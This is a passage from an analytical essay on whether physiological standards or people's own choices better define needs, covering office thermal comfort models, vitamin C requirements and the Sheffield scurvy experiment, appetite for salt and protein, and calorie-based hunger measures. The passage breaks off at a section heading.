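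A sense of control also seems to matter. One study of offices that de Dear and Brager reviewed found that one of the strongest predictors of people's comfort was how much control they thought they had. In large air-conditioned offices without individual controls, people expected cool, even temperatures and soon complained when they did not get them.

Parkinson, de Dear and Brager (2020), in *Nudging the Adaptive Thermal Comfort Model*, repeated the analysis with 60,321 records from offices. For each building, they estimated the indoor temperature at which the average vote would be neutral, and compared it with the average outdoor temperature that month. In naturally ventilated buildings, the relationship was:

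$$T_{\text{neutral}} = 19.7 + 0.28\,T_{\text{outdoor}}$$

The neutral indoor temperature is about 22.5°C in a month that averages 10°C outdoors and about 28°C in a month that averages 30°C. Neutral temperatures were also one to two degrees higher in Asia than in Western countries.

Clothing and air movement, which Fanger's formula already includes, explained about a third of this effect. The rest must come largely from things that heat balance leaves out. The equation is also a statistical summary of people's survey answers, so it is less purely physiological than Fanger's formula, even though its only input is the weather.

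The results from naturally ventilated buildings are hard to reconcile with some older experiments. Fanger let people control the temperature of a climate chamber. His subjects included winter swimmers, workers from a refrigerated storeroom and long-term residents of the tropics, and they all chose roughly the same temperature. De Dear later repeated the test with residents of Singapore and got similar results.

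People who accept an office at 28°C may merely have lowered their expectations, which would make their comfort an adaptive preference. But expectations can also rise. Someone who has worked for years in an air-conditioned office may be unhappy at a temperature they once found pleasant. It isn't obvious whose expectations we should treat as distorted, and we can't find out by measuring heat balance. Chamber results that suggest people everywhere want about the same temperature don't settle the question either, because a chamber has no breeze and no windows to open.

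Treating the chamber temperature as what everyone really wants would also raise energy use. Parkinson and colleagues cite simulations of an office building in which each degree added to the permitted temperature range cut the energy used for heating, cooling and ventilation by roughly 7 to 15%.

### Metabolic rates and women's comfort

One could keep the heat balance method but use more accurate physiological values. Kingma and van Marken Lichtenbelt (2015), in *Energy consumption in buildings and female thermal demand*, argued that the standard metabolic rates, which are based on an average man, may overestimate women's by up to 35%. A person who produces less heat needs a warmer room to stay in balance, so an office set for the average man would be too cold for many women.

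According to HealthDay's *Your office temperature settings may have a gender bias*, two researchers measured 16 young women doing light office work and found metabolic rates well below the standard values. Maastricht University's *Energy-efficient buildings by taking into account female metabolism* reports that women's metabolic rates are 20 to 35% lower than men's.

According to Fanger's formula, if the staff in the office at 22°C produced 20% less heat, the predicted mean vote would fall from −0.75 to about −1.7, and the predicted share of dissatisfied people would rise from 17% to about 60%.

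That is probably an exaggeration. In the global database, a one-unit change in the predicted vote went with a change of only 0.41 in the average actual vote, so a predicted fall of about one unit might mean that women feel only slightly cooler than men. Correcting the metabolic rate also may not make the formula more accurate overall. In the database, the formula already predicts that people in cool rooms will feel colder than they say they do, and a lower metabolic rate would make the prediction colder still. This evidence is only indirect, because Cheung and colleagues divided their data by climate, building type and ventilation rather than by sex.

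The sample of 16 women is large enough to show that a standard value can be badly wrong for some people, but too small to establish a new value for women in general. Kingma and van Marken Lichtenbelt wanted designers to use actual metabolic rates, and thought their approach could also make predictions for smaller groups and individuals. Applying it to individuals would require information about each person's body, and asking them whether they are cold would be much easier.

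### Learning what one person wants

Personal comfort models use data from a person's everyday surroundings to predict how that individual will respond, rather than the average response of a group. Kim and colleagues trained such a model on how people used their own heating and cooling. Cheung and colleagues describe it as far more accurate than Fanger's formula.

This approach returns to revealed preferences, which are easier to trust for room temperature than in most cases where biology seems attractive. People can't feel a vitamin deficiency, but they can feel that a room is cold and correct the setting within minutes. The facts most likely to change their minds are about other things, such as the heating bill or the risk to a sick relative. Their choices may also reflect what they can afford. If someone keeps the heating off all winter to save money, a model trained on that behaviour could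 wrongly predict that they like the cold.

A personal model also has no data on a new occupant, and it can't give two people in one room different air temperatures. A general formula is still useful as a first guess, though the test on the database suggests that a guess from air temperature alone would be about as good. The formula could also help limit what a personal model may do, since a heating system should not let a bedroom become dangerously cold because its occupant has never touched the controls.

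### Inferring a preferred climate from where people live

Ecologists learn which climates suit a species by recording where it lives. In *Future of the human climate niche*, Xu, Kohler and colleagues (2020) applied this method to people. They found that population density is highest where the mean annual temperature (the average over all days and nights of the year) is around 11 to 15°C, with a smaller peak at about 20 to 25°C. Reconstructions of past populations suggest that this pattern has changed little in 6,000 years. Xu and colleagues concluded that it probably reflects "fundamental constraints on human populations".

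The result depends heavily on whether one measures the number of people or the number per square kilometre. Klinger and Ryan (2022), in *Population distribution within the human climate niche*, found that more people live in places that average 20 to 30°C than in places that average 10 to 20°C, partly because the warmer range has more land. The warmer range also has more of the world's most crowded land, but population density is higher in the cooler range, even after accounting for rainfall. The two measures give much more similar results for severe cold. Less than 1% of people live where the average is below freezing, although such places make up almost a fifth of the land outside Antarctica and Greenland.

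People may also have settled where they did for reasons other than temperature. Lenton, Xu and colleagues acknowledge in *Quantifying the human cost of global warming* (2023) that the niche is largely that of people who depend on farming, and that hunter-gatherers probably had a broader one. Wheat and cattle have their own climate limits, and people have to live near their food or trade for it. The climate researcher Richard Klein adds, in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to research quantifying the impact of increased average temperature*, that several large river deltas, which have long attracted settlers, happen to lie in the favoured zones.

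Xu and colleagues had anticipated the suggestion that the pattern is merely left over from early farming. They replied that about half the world's people still depend on small farms, where extreme temperatures make physical work harder, and that heat also affects mood and mental performance. They also cite a study of 166 countries that compared each country's economic output in warmer and cooler years. It found that output was highest at an annual average of about 13°C, in both rich and poor countries and in both farming and other industries.

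The economic study is good evidence that temperature still matters, because comparing a country with itself removes many differences of history and culture. But it measures what people produce, not what they like. Even if 13°C is the best average temperature for an economy, people may prefer to live somewhere warmer and earn less.

Lenton and colleagues themselves say that human perceptions of comfort evolved to keep us near 22 to 26°C, about ten degrees above the main peak at 13°C. People in the most densely settled climates spend much of the year keeping warm with clothes, walls and fires. The map shows where people could make a living with this help, so it would be a poor guide to the room temperature they want.

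Lenton and colleagues used the niche to estimate the effect of climate change on people. They calculated where people would live if the population kept its historical relationship with temperature as the climate warmed, and compared this with where people actually live. By this measure, warming has already left more than 600 million people, about 9% of the population, outside the niche. These people live in conditions that have historically supported fewer people, but the figure does not measure how many of them are suffering or would like to move.

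Most of these people have not moved, but that is not good evidence that they prefer to stay. Klinger and Ryan note that when ecologists reason about niches, they assume that organisms can reach the whole landscape and choose the best part of it. A farmer who cannot sell her land or cross a border does not have that choice.

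## Nutrient requirements and what appetite detects

Unlike a cold room, a poor diet can be hard to notice, because a meal can be filling and taste good without containing everything the body needs. Nutritionists have measured how much of each vitamin and mineral people require, so a minimum standard for diet may seem easy to set. It might be unnecessary, though, if people who run short of a nutrient start to want foods that contain it, because their choices would already reflect what they need.

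### How a committee sets a requirement

A committee begins by choosing a sign of adequacy, something measurable that shows a person is getting enough of the nutrient. For vitamin C, this could be the absence of scurvy, a disease in which gums swell and bleed and wounds fail to heal, or it could be a particular level of the vitamin in the blood. The committee then estimates the average requirement, the daily intake that would be enough for half of a group. As the US National Academies point out, that amount is too little for the other half. The recommended intake is therefore higher:

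$$\text{recommended intake} = \text{average requirement} + 2 \times \text{standard deviation}$$

The standard deviation measures how much people's requirements differ. If requirements follow a bell-shaped curve, this intake is enough for about 98% of people.

Recommendations for vitamin C vary widely because committees have used different signs to judge whether intake is adequate. The table combines figures from *Are the UK's vitamin C recommendations evidence-based?* (Hemilä and Chalker, 2026) and the Nordic Council of Ministers' *Vitamin C*.

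| | Men (mg a day) | Women (mg a day) | Sign of adequacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 40 | 40 | Most people have measurable vitamin C in their blood plasma |
| US | 90 | 75 | Certain immune cells hold plenty of vitamin C, and little escapes in urine |
| Nordic countries | 110 | 95 | Plasma contains 50 micromoles of vitamin C per litre |

The Nordic average requirement of vitamin C for men is 90 mg a day, so the recommended 110 mg implies a standard deviation of about 10 mg. A man who eats 95 mg a day is half a standard deviation above the average requirement, so he has a 70% chance of getting enough, according to a table from the National Academies. People can eat less than the recommended amount without lacking vitamin C. The survey Hemilä and Chalker cite, in which a third of people in the UK ate less than 40 mg a day, therefore doesn't show that a third of the country is deficient.

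The UK's Department of Health (1991) instead started with the recommended intake of vitamin C. It chose 40 mg, noting that an adult who eats this much has a reserve of about 900 mg, enough to last at least a month without any vitamin C. It set the lower limit at 10 mg because that amount prevents scurvy. It then interpolated an average requirement of 25 mg, halfway between the two.

A man who eats 60 mg of vitamin C a day meets the British standard but not the American one, and measuring his blood more carefully would not resolve the disagreement.

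### The Sheffield experiment

Experts already disagreed in this way about vitamin C during the Second World War. The League of Nations had put the requirement at 30 mg a day, and an American committee had recommended 75 mg. *Vitamin C Requirement of Human Adults* (Bartley, Krebs and O'Brien, 1953) traced the gap to "the different standards used": the high estimates came from studies of how much vitamin C the body can hold, and the low ones from studies of scurvy.

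Britain's Medical Research Council wanted better evidence for planning wartime diets, so in October 1944 it began an experiment in Sheffield under the biochemist Hans Krebs. *Vitamin-C Requirement of Human Adults* (Peters, Coward, Krebs and colleagues, 1948) describes the design. Nineteen men and one woman, most of them conscientious objectors, ate a diet that was adequate except that it contained only about 1 mg of vitamin C a day. Ten received no supplement, seven received 10 mg a day and three received 70 mg. Everyone took seven identical tablets a day, some of which were dummies, and neither the volunteers nor the doctors examining them knew who was in which group.

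The deprived volunteers had almost no vitamin C in their plasma after about five weeks, but the doctors found no sign of illness for 17 weeks. Hair follicles on the volunteers' arms and legs then became blocked and later bled, and after about 30 weeks their gums began to swell. The volunteers felt nothing when the bleeding under the skin began and did not complain of pain or weakness.

The deficiency was more dangerous than it felt. One man developed severe chest pain and struggled to breathe 19 hours after heavy exercise, and 18 days later another had chest pain and a partial heart block. Both recovered from the acute illness within about a day of receiving large doses of vitamin C. In *The Sheffield Experiment on the Vitamin C Requirement of Human Adults* (1953), Krebs suggested that the cause might have been a small haemorrhage in the heart, though he thought this would remain uncertain.

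A dose of 10 mg a day cured scurvy in all six volunteers treated with it, and it protected others for up to 424 days. Peters and colleagues tripled this dose to allow for differences between people and a margin of safety, which gave the League of Nations' figure of 30 mg. They called this "a matter of judgment".

### Measuring scars instead of scurvy

The researchers also cut the volunteers' thighs, removed the scars three weeks later and measured the force needed to break them. Scars from the 10 mg and 70 mg groups broke at 12 to 31 kilograms per square centimetre, while three scars from deprived volunteers broke at 6 to 8.8. Since the two supplemented groups had the same range, Peters and colleagues concluded that 10 mg was enough for normal healing.

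Philippe and Margaux Hujoel reanalysed these measurements in 2021 with modern statistical methods. They concluded that preventing weak scars in 97.5% of the population requires 95 mg of vitamin C a day, according to the University of Washington's *New analysis of landmark scurvy study leads to update on vitamin C* (2021). That is more than double the 45 mg that the World Health Organization recommends, based partly on the Sheffield results. In the new analysis, scars were 42% weaker at 10 mg a day than at 80 mg.

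The original conclusion was not secure, because a range as wide as 12 to 31 could easily hide a real difference between the groups. But the new figure is also uncertain. Only three volunteers received 70 mg from the start, and estimating the needs of 97.5% of a population from 20 people depends heavily on assumptions about how those needs vary. Weak scars were also not always badly healed, since four of nine that the original team examined under a microscope had healed satisfactorily.

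Hemilä and Chalker add colds to the list of harms. In Sheffield, colds lasted an average of 6.4 days in the deprived volunteers and 3.3 days in the others, but the statistician who analysed these figures at the time found no conclusive evidence of a difference. Hemilä and Chalker also collected eight trials in which extra vitamin C helped people who already ate more than 10 mg a day. Because they chose trials that had found a benefit, the collection is weak evidence for raising everyone's intake. In one trial, ultramarathon runners already getting about 500 mg a day had fewer colds with a supplement, but a parallel trial found no benefit for sedentary people. Hemilä and Chalker conclude that no single minimum applies to everyone.

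### Whether people feel the shortage

Neither Peters and colleagues nor Krebs mentions the deprived volunteers craving fruit or vegetables, or says whether anyone asked. *Vitamin C pharmacokinetics in healthy volunteers* (1996) describes a later American experiment in which seven people spent four to six months in hospital on a diet with less than 5 mg of vitamin C a day, plus measured doses of the vitamin. At 30 mg a day, six of the seven felt tired and irritable, according to the NIH (1996), the US government's medical research agency.

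Months in hospital might have caused the tiredness and irritability. Even if the low dose caused them, few people would infer from feeling tired that they should eat an orange. For appetite to serve in place of a nutrient requirement, it would have to make them want the orange.

### Salt appetite in animals and people

Many animals have an appetite for sodium, which they get mostly from salt. *Sex Differences in Salt Appetite* (Santollo, Daniels and colleagues, 2023) reports that a rat short of sodium starts to drink salty water within milliseconds of first tasting it. The rat has had no chance to learn that salt will help, so the response must be innate. Sodium-deprived rats even accept concentrated salt water that they would normally reject. Moose and deer visit salt deposits when sodium is scarce, and some animals risk attack by predators to reach them.

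People like salt too, but apparently not because they need it. Leshem (2020), in *Salt need needs investigation*, found no reliable study in which people short of salt spontaneously wanted it. The review notes two possible exceptions, both studies Leshem co-wrote. People can die from a lack of sodium even when salt is within reach. Athletes are at risk during long exertion, and it can take an alert health worker to recognise the deficiency.

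These deaths are weaker evidence of a missing appetite than they seem. An athlete's blood sodium can also fall from drinking too much water, in which case the body may be reacting to a problem that few of our ancestors faced. Dietary salt shortage is also rare, so most people never get the chance to show whether they would seek salt. According to *The Sodium Priority Hypothesis* (Keast, Costanzo and colleagues, 2026), the Yanomami, an Amazonian people, add no salt to their food but avoid sodium deficiency because their hormones make the body retain sodium.

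Keast and colleagues are also less dismissive of the human evidence than Leshem. They report that people found salty food modestly more attractive after researchers depleted them of sodium, and they describe the evidence overall as "suggestive but heterogeneous". Some illnesses that make the body lose salt have a clearer effect. For example, children with congenital adrenal hyperplasia often prefer salt to their medicine. Leshem suggests that they may learn to like salt because it quickly makes them feel better, whereas rats don't have to learn this.

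A liking for salt is poor evidence of a need for it, and someone who inferred the requirement from people's choices would set it much too high. Leshem puts the requirement at about 1.3 grams a day, and people almost everywhere eat far more. Many researchers blame the excess for millions of deaths a year.

### Clara Davis's infants

The best-known evidence that people can choose a healthy diet by instinct comes from the American paediatrician Clara Davis. In 1939, she published a six-year study in which 15 infants, many of them malnourished at the start, chose freely from 33 foods. No two children ate the same combination, but all became and stayed healthy. Brunstrom and Schatzker (2022), in *Micronutrients and food choice*, say that nobody has tried to replicate the study, which would not meet today's ethical standards.

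Davis used a nutritionist's knowledge to draw up the menu and offered only wholesome foods. An infant who ate a reasonable variety of them would have done well without detecting any nutrient, and the study cannot show what would have happened with biscuits and sweets on the tray. Her results are good evidence that young children do not need an adult to plan each meal once an adult has chosen the foods.

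By 1933, researchers had found that rats could become deficient in a vitamin even when it was available, if they were offered too many foods or if the flavour paired with the vitamin changed unpredictably. In *How Micronutrient Status May Affect Eating Behavior*, Alanazi, Allen and colleagues (2026) think these results may be especially relevant to people who eat a wide range of processed foods.

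### Choosing between pictures of fruit and vegetables

Brunstrom and Schatzker looked for nutritional wisdom in adults without depriving them of anything. In their first experiment, 45 staff and students at the University of Bristol chose which of two pictured pairs of foods they would rather include in a meal. The foods were apple, banana, blackberries, carrots, celery and cucumber. Each participant made 210 choices, enough to compare every possible pair with every other.

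The researchers gave each pair of foods two scores. For the first, total micronutrients, they added up the percentage of the recommended daily amount that the pair supplied for each of 21 vitamins and minerals, capping each nutrient at 100%. The second, complementarity, measured how much the two foods differed in the micronutrients they supplied. Bananas and blackberries score fairly well on complementarity because bananas contain much more vitamin B6 and blackberries much more vitamin K.

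Participants chose a mixed pair over a double helping of one food 57% of the time. They also tended to prefer pairs with higher scores, even after the researchers allowed for energy content and left out the double helpings. On average, energy content had about twice as much influence as total micronutrients. The estimates varied so much between participants that roughly a third probably tended to prefer pairs with lower scores.

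A second experiment, with 83 people and six different foods, found the same pattern after allowing for what participants knew about nutrition. Brunstrom and Schatzker then examined 1,086 records of two-part meals, such as steak and chips, from a British national survey. The two foods in a meal complemented each other more often than chance would predict, and less often supplied more of a nutrient than a person could use.

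With only six foods, it is hard to tell whether participants were interested in nutrients or liked particular vegetables. A portion of carrots contains 276% of a day's vitamin A, and none of the other foods in the first experiment contains more than 9%. Pairing carrots with any other food therefore produces a large difference, so a participant who simply liked carrots could seem to be seeking complementary nutrients. Broccoli stands out similarly in the second experiment. The survey of real meals avoids this problem, but people inherit most of their meal combinations from the food culture they grew up in.

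Even if the pattern is real, it does not show that appetite can replace measured nutrient requirements. For that, appetite would have to change when a person runs short of a nutrient. The researchers did not test this, and none of the participants was known to have a deficiency.

### An appetite for protein

The evidence is much better for protein. Raubenheimer and Simpson (2023), in *Protein appetite as an integrator in the obesity system*, argue that people regulate how much protein they eat more tightly than how much fat or carbohydrate. If so, people who eat food with less protein in it will eat more food. Suppose someone aims for $P$ calories of protein a day and protein makes up a fraction $p$ of the calories in their diet. Their total intake is then:

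$$E = \frac{P}{p}$$

A person who aims for 300 calories of protein will eat 2,000 calories if protein makes up 15% of their diet. If the share falls to 12%, they must eat 2,500 calories to get the same amount.

Across 44 studies that let people eat as much as they liked, total intake rose as the share of protein fell from 30% to 10%, though by less than the formula predicts. In another experiment, people could choose their foods after two weeks on a diet with only 5% protein. They picked savoury, high-protein foods and made up for some of the shortage without eating more calories overall. A plausible signal is FGF21, a hormone the liver releases when protein runs low. It makes mice choose more protein, and its level also rises in people on low-protein diets.

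Raubenheimer and Simpson are defending their own theory, and one result fits it badly. In three randomised trials, people ate more as protein fell to 10% of the diet, but their intake did not rise further when it fell to 5%. Raubenheimer and Simpson suggest that the response breaks down when protein falls below the body's requirement. If so, eating more fails to protect people when the shortage is worst, and they need to have higher-protein food available to choose.

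Even when the appetite for protein works, it can do harm. Someone surrounded by cheap, low-protein food may get enough protein only by eating too many calories. Their choices would correctly show that they need protein, but giving them more of the same food would make them gain weight.

### Why an appetite for vitamins is hard to rule out

Alanazi, Brunstrom, Schatzker and colleagues argue that nutritionists have been too quick to assume that people have no appetite for vitamins and minerals. Apart from work on sodium, they found no experiment since before the Second World War that tested whether a shortage changes what people choose. They point to two recent reviews that deny any such mechanism in humans without citing data.

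There are three ways appetite could lead people to the nutrients they need. People can taste a few nutrients directly, such as sodium. They might also learn to like the flavour of a food that relieved an earlier shortage, or a shortage might make them more willing to try unfamiliar foods. Someone who has never been short of a nutrient would first have to find out which foods help, and could be harmed before doing so.

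The Sheffield results make this kind of learning hard to imagine for vitamin C. The volunteers went for months without symptoms, and once treatment began their gums took 10 to 14 weeks to recover. A person would have to connect a food with a benefit that came long afterward, with many other meals in between. Tiredness might lift sooner, which would make learning easier, but nobody has shown that people make the connection.

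Researchers could test the hypothesis cheaply. If people eat fruit and vegetables partly because they need vitamin C, those who take a vitamin C tablet should eat less of these foods than those who take a placebo. Until someone runs such trials, the case for a vitamin appetite rests mainly on animal studies.

### What to leave to appetite

People seek food energy and protein without being told to, so setting a minimum intake for these matters mostly when people cannot afford or obtain enough food. They also seek salt, but for its taste, and they usually eat more than enough to prevent a shortage. They can lack vitamin C for months without noticing, so an algorithm that learned from their shopping might keep recommending the meals that caused the shortage.

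The minimum requirement for vitamin C is also easy to supply. The Sheffield results justify at least 10 mg a day, and a committee unsure whether to recommend 40 or 95 can choose the higher figure with little risk, because the body excretes much of what it does not use. Choosing the higher figure for salt or calories would be harmful, because too much is dangerous as well as too little. When a nutrient is added to a common food, as many governments do with iodine in salt, people do not have to notice a shortage themselves.

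Most people who learned that they were likely to get scurvy would presumably take a vitamin C tablet. It is harder to predict whether they would take another 50 mg a day because it might make their scars stronger, especially if they disliked fruit. The Sheffield volunteers understood the risks of going without vitamin C and accepted them for the sake of the research. When Krebs and his colleagues decided to shorten the deprivation for some of them after the two heart emergencies, the volunteers replied that their own safety should not stand in the way of the trial.

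## Calorie thresholds and what poor households buy

Governments and UN agencies use calorie requirements to count the hungry and to decide who is poor. Appetite drives people to seek energy, but many households that fall short of the requirement spend some of their money on tastier food instead of more food. The requirement is therefore an imperfect guide to what hungry people will buy. Either it is wrong for these households, or they want something else more than the missing calories, or they don't realize they need more.

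### How the UN counts the hungry

*The State of Food Security and Nutrition in the World 2026* (UNICEF, 2026), the annual report of five UN agencies, estimates that 645 million people, or 7.8% of the world's population, faced hunger in 2025. That is 43 million fewer than in 2022. The European Commission's summary of the report (Knowledge4Policy, 2026) gives a range of 608 to 696 million.

The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) estimates this figure for each country with a statistical model. The 2023 edition of its *Methodological notes for the food security and nutrition indicators* describes the model. The FAO first works out how much energy healthy people of each age and sex need, given their height, a healthy weight for that height and their physical activity. Healthy people differ, so each group has a range of requirements, and the FAO uses the bottom of it. It then averages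 these lower limits across the population to get the minimum requirement, $M$.

The FAO then estimates how many calories people eat on average, mostly from national records of food production and trade, because few countries survey people's diets every year. It also estimates how unequally people share those calories. The prevalence of undernourishment (PoU) is the part of the resulting distribution that lies below the minimum:

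$$\text{PoU} = \int_{x<M} f(x)\,dx$$

Here $x$ is a person's usual daily intake and $f(x)$ describes how common each level of intake is.

The result depends heavily on the estimate of inequality. Suppose people in a country eat 2,400 calories a day on average and the minimum is 1,800. If the standard deviation of intake is 25% of the average, the model puts 15% of the population below the minimum. If it is 30%, the figure rises to 20% with the same amount of food. In the Food Security Portal's *Measuring the state of global food insecurity* (2026), the economist Derek Headey points out that growing inequality in the FAO's estimates pushed hunger figures up between 2014 and 2022, but he found no survey evidence that incomes in poorer countries had become more unequal.

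Calorie thresholds also determine who counts as poor. Most developing countries set their poverty line at the income at which households, on average, reach a minimum number of calories (Jensen and Miller 2010, *A Revealed Preference Approach to Measuring Hunger and Undernutrition*). China's government used 2,100 calories per person a day.

### Why a threshold says little about one person

The FAO acknowledges that the data usually available cannot reliably show which individuals are undernourished. Jensen and Miller calculate that an inactive 85-year-old woman who weighs 50 kilograms needs 1,351 calories a day, while a very active 25-year-old man who weighs 100 kilograms needs 4,264. Researchers can record age and weight, but metabolism and physical activity are harder to measure across a whole population. People with diarrhoea also absorb only part of what they eat, so they can eat more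 than their requirement and still absorb too few calories.

One alternative is to ask people, as the FAO has done since 2014 with eight survey questions about experiences such as going a whole day without eating. The answers are hard to compare between countries. By this measure, 7.7% of people were severely food insecure in Niger, where about half the population lived in extreme poverty in 2021. The figure was over 20% in Jamaica and Peru, where less than 5% of people are that poor. Headey finds these results implausible.

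Poor households' purchases don't fit the calorie thresholds well either. In an earlier study, Jensen and Miller subsidised rice and wheat for very poor households in China that were eating 20 to 40% fewer calories than recommended. The households bought less of the subsidised staple and more of other foods, and the researchers found no evidence that they ate more calories overall.

### The share of calories from staples

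Jensen and Miller think that what people buy can show whether they are hungry. Hunger is very unpleasant and causes headaches, dizziness and a loss of energy, so people who can't afford enough food should buy mostly the cheapest calories available, usually from a staple such as rice, wheat or cassava. Once their hunger has eased, extra calories matter much less to them, and they start paying for taste and variety. If so, an observer can tell that people have passed subsistence when the staple's share of their calories starts to fall, without knowing how many calories they needed.

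In their model, a person chooses an amount $x_1$ of the staple and an amount $x_2$ of a tastier food to make the following as large as possible:

$$v = u(x_1, x_2) - f(c_1x_1 + c_2x_2 - s)$$

The first term, $u$, is the benefit the person gets from the foods apart from relief from hunger. The two foods contain $c_1$ and $c_2$ calories per unit, respectively, and the person needs $s$ calories to subsist. The function $f$ is the penalty for hunger, which rises steeply when calories fall below $s$ and hardly changes when they are well above it.

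If the foods cost $p_1$ and $p_2$, the person does best when the last yuan spent on each brings the same benefit:

$$\frac{u_1 - c_1 f'}{p_1} = \frac{u_2 - c_2 f'}{p_2}$$

Here $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the enjoyment from one more unit of each food, and $f'$ is the negative slope of the penalty. For a very hungry person, $f'$ is so steeply negative that only calories per yuan matter, and the staple provides more of them, but as the person becomes well fed, $f'$ gets close to zero and the choice depends on taste and price.

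Suppose 1,000 calories of rice cost 1 yuan and 1,000 calories of pork cost 5 yuan. This ratio is realistic because, in the healthy diet that UNICEF and the other agencies describe, starchy staples provide half the calories for about a sixth of the cost, so calories from other foods cost about five times as much. A clerk needs 2,000 calories a day to stop being hungry, and a labourer needs 3,000. For simplicity, assume both buy only rice until they have enough calories, then spend any remaining money replacing rice with pork. Replacing 100 calories of rice with pork costs an extra 0.40 yuan.

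| Food budget (yuan a day) | Clerk's calories | Clerk's share from rice | Labourer's calories | Labourer's share from rice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.50 | 1,500 | 100% | 1,500 | 100% |
| 2.50 | 2,000 | 94% | 2,500 | 100% |
| 3.00 | 2,000 | 88% | 3,000 | 100% |
| 4.00 | 2,000 | 75% | 3,000 | 92% |

With a threshold of 2,100 calories, we would count the clerk as hungry on every budget, even when a quarter of the clerk's calories come from pork. We would also count the labourer as adequately fed on 2.50 yuan, even though the labourer is still 500 calories short. The share of calories from rice avoids both mistakes. But it is 100% for the labourer on both 1.50 and 2.50 yuan, so it can't show how severe the hunger is.

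Even the very poor eat more than rice, because they need cooking oil and more protein than rice provides. Rice is low in lysine, a component of protein that the body can't make, and bean curd is a cheap source of it. Jensen and Miller used prices from Hunan province to find the cheapest mix of rice, bean curd and oil that would meet a person's needs. For an active man of average Chinese build, the mix included 586 grams of rice and 134 grams of bean curd a day, and rice supplied 84% of the calories. Across all the people they modelled, this share varied only from 79 to 86%, even though the highest calorie requirement was three times the lowest. They therefore treated anyone who gets more than 80% of their calories from the staple as probably undernourished.

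### Two opposite trends in China

Jensen and Miller applied both measures to the China Health and Nutrition Survey, in which members of about 3,800 households in nine provinces reported everything they had eaten on each of three days.

| Share of households counted as hungry | 1991 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 2,100 calories per person a day | 53% | 67% |
| More than 80% of calories from the staple | 49% | 32% |

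Incomes grew quickly in these years, so the second row is easier to believe. People ate fewer calories as they replaced cereals with meat. They may also have needed fewer, which is the explanation Angus Deaton and Jean Drèze suggested for a similar decline in India, where machines had taken over some physical work.

The lower figure for 2000 measures something different from the calorie threshold. As Jensen and Miller say, the threshold shows how many households miss a fixed standard, while the staple share shows how many behave as if calories were their priority. The staple share is also an imperfect measure of behaviour, because the model assumes that without hunger, people would eat the two foods in the same proportions at any level of wealth. If people would want relatively more meat as they grew richer anyway, their share of rice could fall while they were still hungry. In the survey,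 the staple share among the very poorest households averaged slightly under 80%, so the cut-off classifies some of them as having enough.

Some people might also start buying tastier food while they are still undernourished. Jensen and Miller say there is little evidence that this happens systematically, but admit in a footnote that nobody can test it, because researchers can't reliably tell who is malnourished. They also argue that it may not matter, since a policy-maker should perhaps care about calories only as much as consumers do. That would mean judging what is good for people by what they choose. The Sheffield volunteers' unnoticed lack of vitamin C is a reason to doubt this, because people can feel hunger but may not feel all the harm a poor diet does to them or their children.

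### Indian migrants who kept their home cuisine

The method also assumes that hungry people will eat whichever common staple is cheapest. *The Caloric Costs of Culture* (Atkin, 2016) studied people in India who often didn't. Preferences for staple foods vary greatly by region there. People in Kerala ate 13 times as much rice as wheat, while people in Punjab ate 10 times as much wheat as rice, although the relative price of the two was similar in both states.

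Atkin used national surveys from 1983 and 1987–88 that recorded what about 240,000 households had consumed of 169 foods in the previous month. The surveys also recorded whether the husband or wife had moved from another state, which was true of about 6% of households. Because interviewers visited ten households in each village or small urban area, Atkin could compare migrants with neighbours who faced the same prices. He adjusted for differences in food spending, family size, family members' ages and type of work.

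Migrants got 1.6% fewer calories than their neighbours for the same food spending. A typical household would lose about as many calories if it cut its food budget by 2.5%. Part of the gap could reflect other differences between migrants and locals, but it appeared only where the typical diet of the migrants' home state provided fewer calories per rupee than the local diet. Those migrants got 3.2% fewer calories than their neighbours, or 7.2% fewer if both husband and wife had migrated. The quarter of migrants whose home diets were cheapest at local prices got 2.1% *more* calories than their neighbours.

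Couples with the 7.2% loss had a median intake of 2,156 calories per person a day. Atkin calculated that with their neighbours' tastes, their median intake would have been 2,317 calories, and the proportion below India's official norms (2,400 calories in rural areas and 2,100 in towns) would have fallen from 57% to 46%.

Poor migrants also lost calories, though the loss was smaller. Migrants with below-median spending got 1.1% fewer calories than comparable neighbours. In the poorest quarter the estimated loss was 1.4%, but there were too few households to rule out chance. Among couples with unsuitable tastes who were already well below the calorie norms, the estimated loss was about 5%. This last figure is less reliable because Atkin selected these households by their calorie intake, which is also the outcome he was measuring.

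A migrant from Punjab who keeps eating wheat in a village where rice is cheaper would be hard to classify with Jensen and Miller's method. She may be hungry and still prefer wheat, but because she gets hardly any of her calories from the cheapest staple, one might infer that she is no longer hungry. Jensen and Miller mention the similar puzzle that very poor people rarely eat the cheapest grains, such as millet. They leave millet out of their calculation partly because many people don't know how to cook it.

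### Mistake or preference

The loss shrank over time, as it should have if the migrants were making a mistake, perhaps because they did not know the local foods or how to prepare them. But among migrants whose home diet was expensive locally, a loss of 1.7% remained even when they had arrived at least 20 years earlier. Literate households, which could presumably find information more easily, lost no less than others.

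Atkin also compared households in which only one spouse had migrated. Among those with unsuitable tastes, the loss was 1.9% when only the wife had migrated and 3.3% when only the husband had. If ignorance were the cause, the loss should have been larger when the wife was the newcomer, because women usually buy and prepare the food in Indian households. Atkin's explanation is that husbands have more say in household decisions, so the family eats what the husband grew up with.

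These results are good evidence that the migrants preferred their home food and were not just unaware of the alternatives. Atkin also found that they kept less closely to their home diet where it was most expensive, which he takes as a sign that they knew they were giving up nutrition to eat it. That inference is weaker, because someone who had never heard of calories would also buy less of an expensive food. As Atkin recognises, people may also be unaware of the health effects of eating too little, or give them too little weight, since some appear only years later. The migrants could therefore have known the prices of rice and wheat and still misjudged how their choice would affect their health.

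There is some evidence of harm. In later surveys from 2005 and 2011, young children in migrant households were about 0.22 standard deviations lighter and shorter for their age than other children in the same village. But those surveys did not record which state families had come from, so Atkin could not check whether the difference was larger where home foods were expensive.

People can still prefer familiar food in much worse conditions. After the Bengal famine of 1943, which killed at least 1.5 million people, an official commission reported little success in persuading people to eat wheat and millet at home instead of rice. Its members saw wheat going bad in grain stores. The hungriest may have had no money for rice or wheat, or no way to cook the wheat, so this is not good evidence that people preferred starvation to wheat.

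Researchers could separate the two readings by telling a random selection of migrant families how many calories each local food provides per rupee and how undereating affects children's growth, while leaving their money and the prices unchanged. If the families switched to cheaper foods, their earlier choices probably rested on a mistake. If they understood the information and kept their diet, they probably valued their food culture more than the lost calories. The researchers would also need to record what each person in the household ate. Otherwise a husband's informed preference for wheat could be mistaken for the preference of the whole family, including children who had no say.

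### Which food a minimum should pay for

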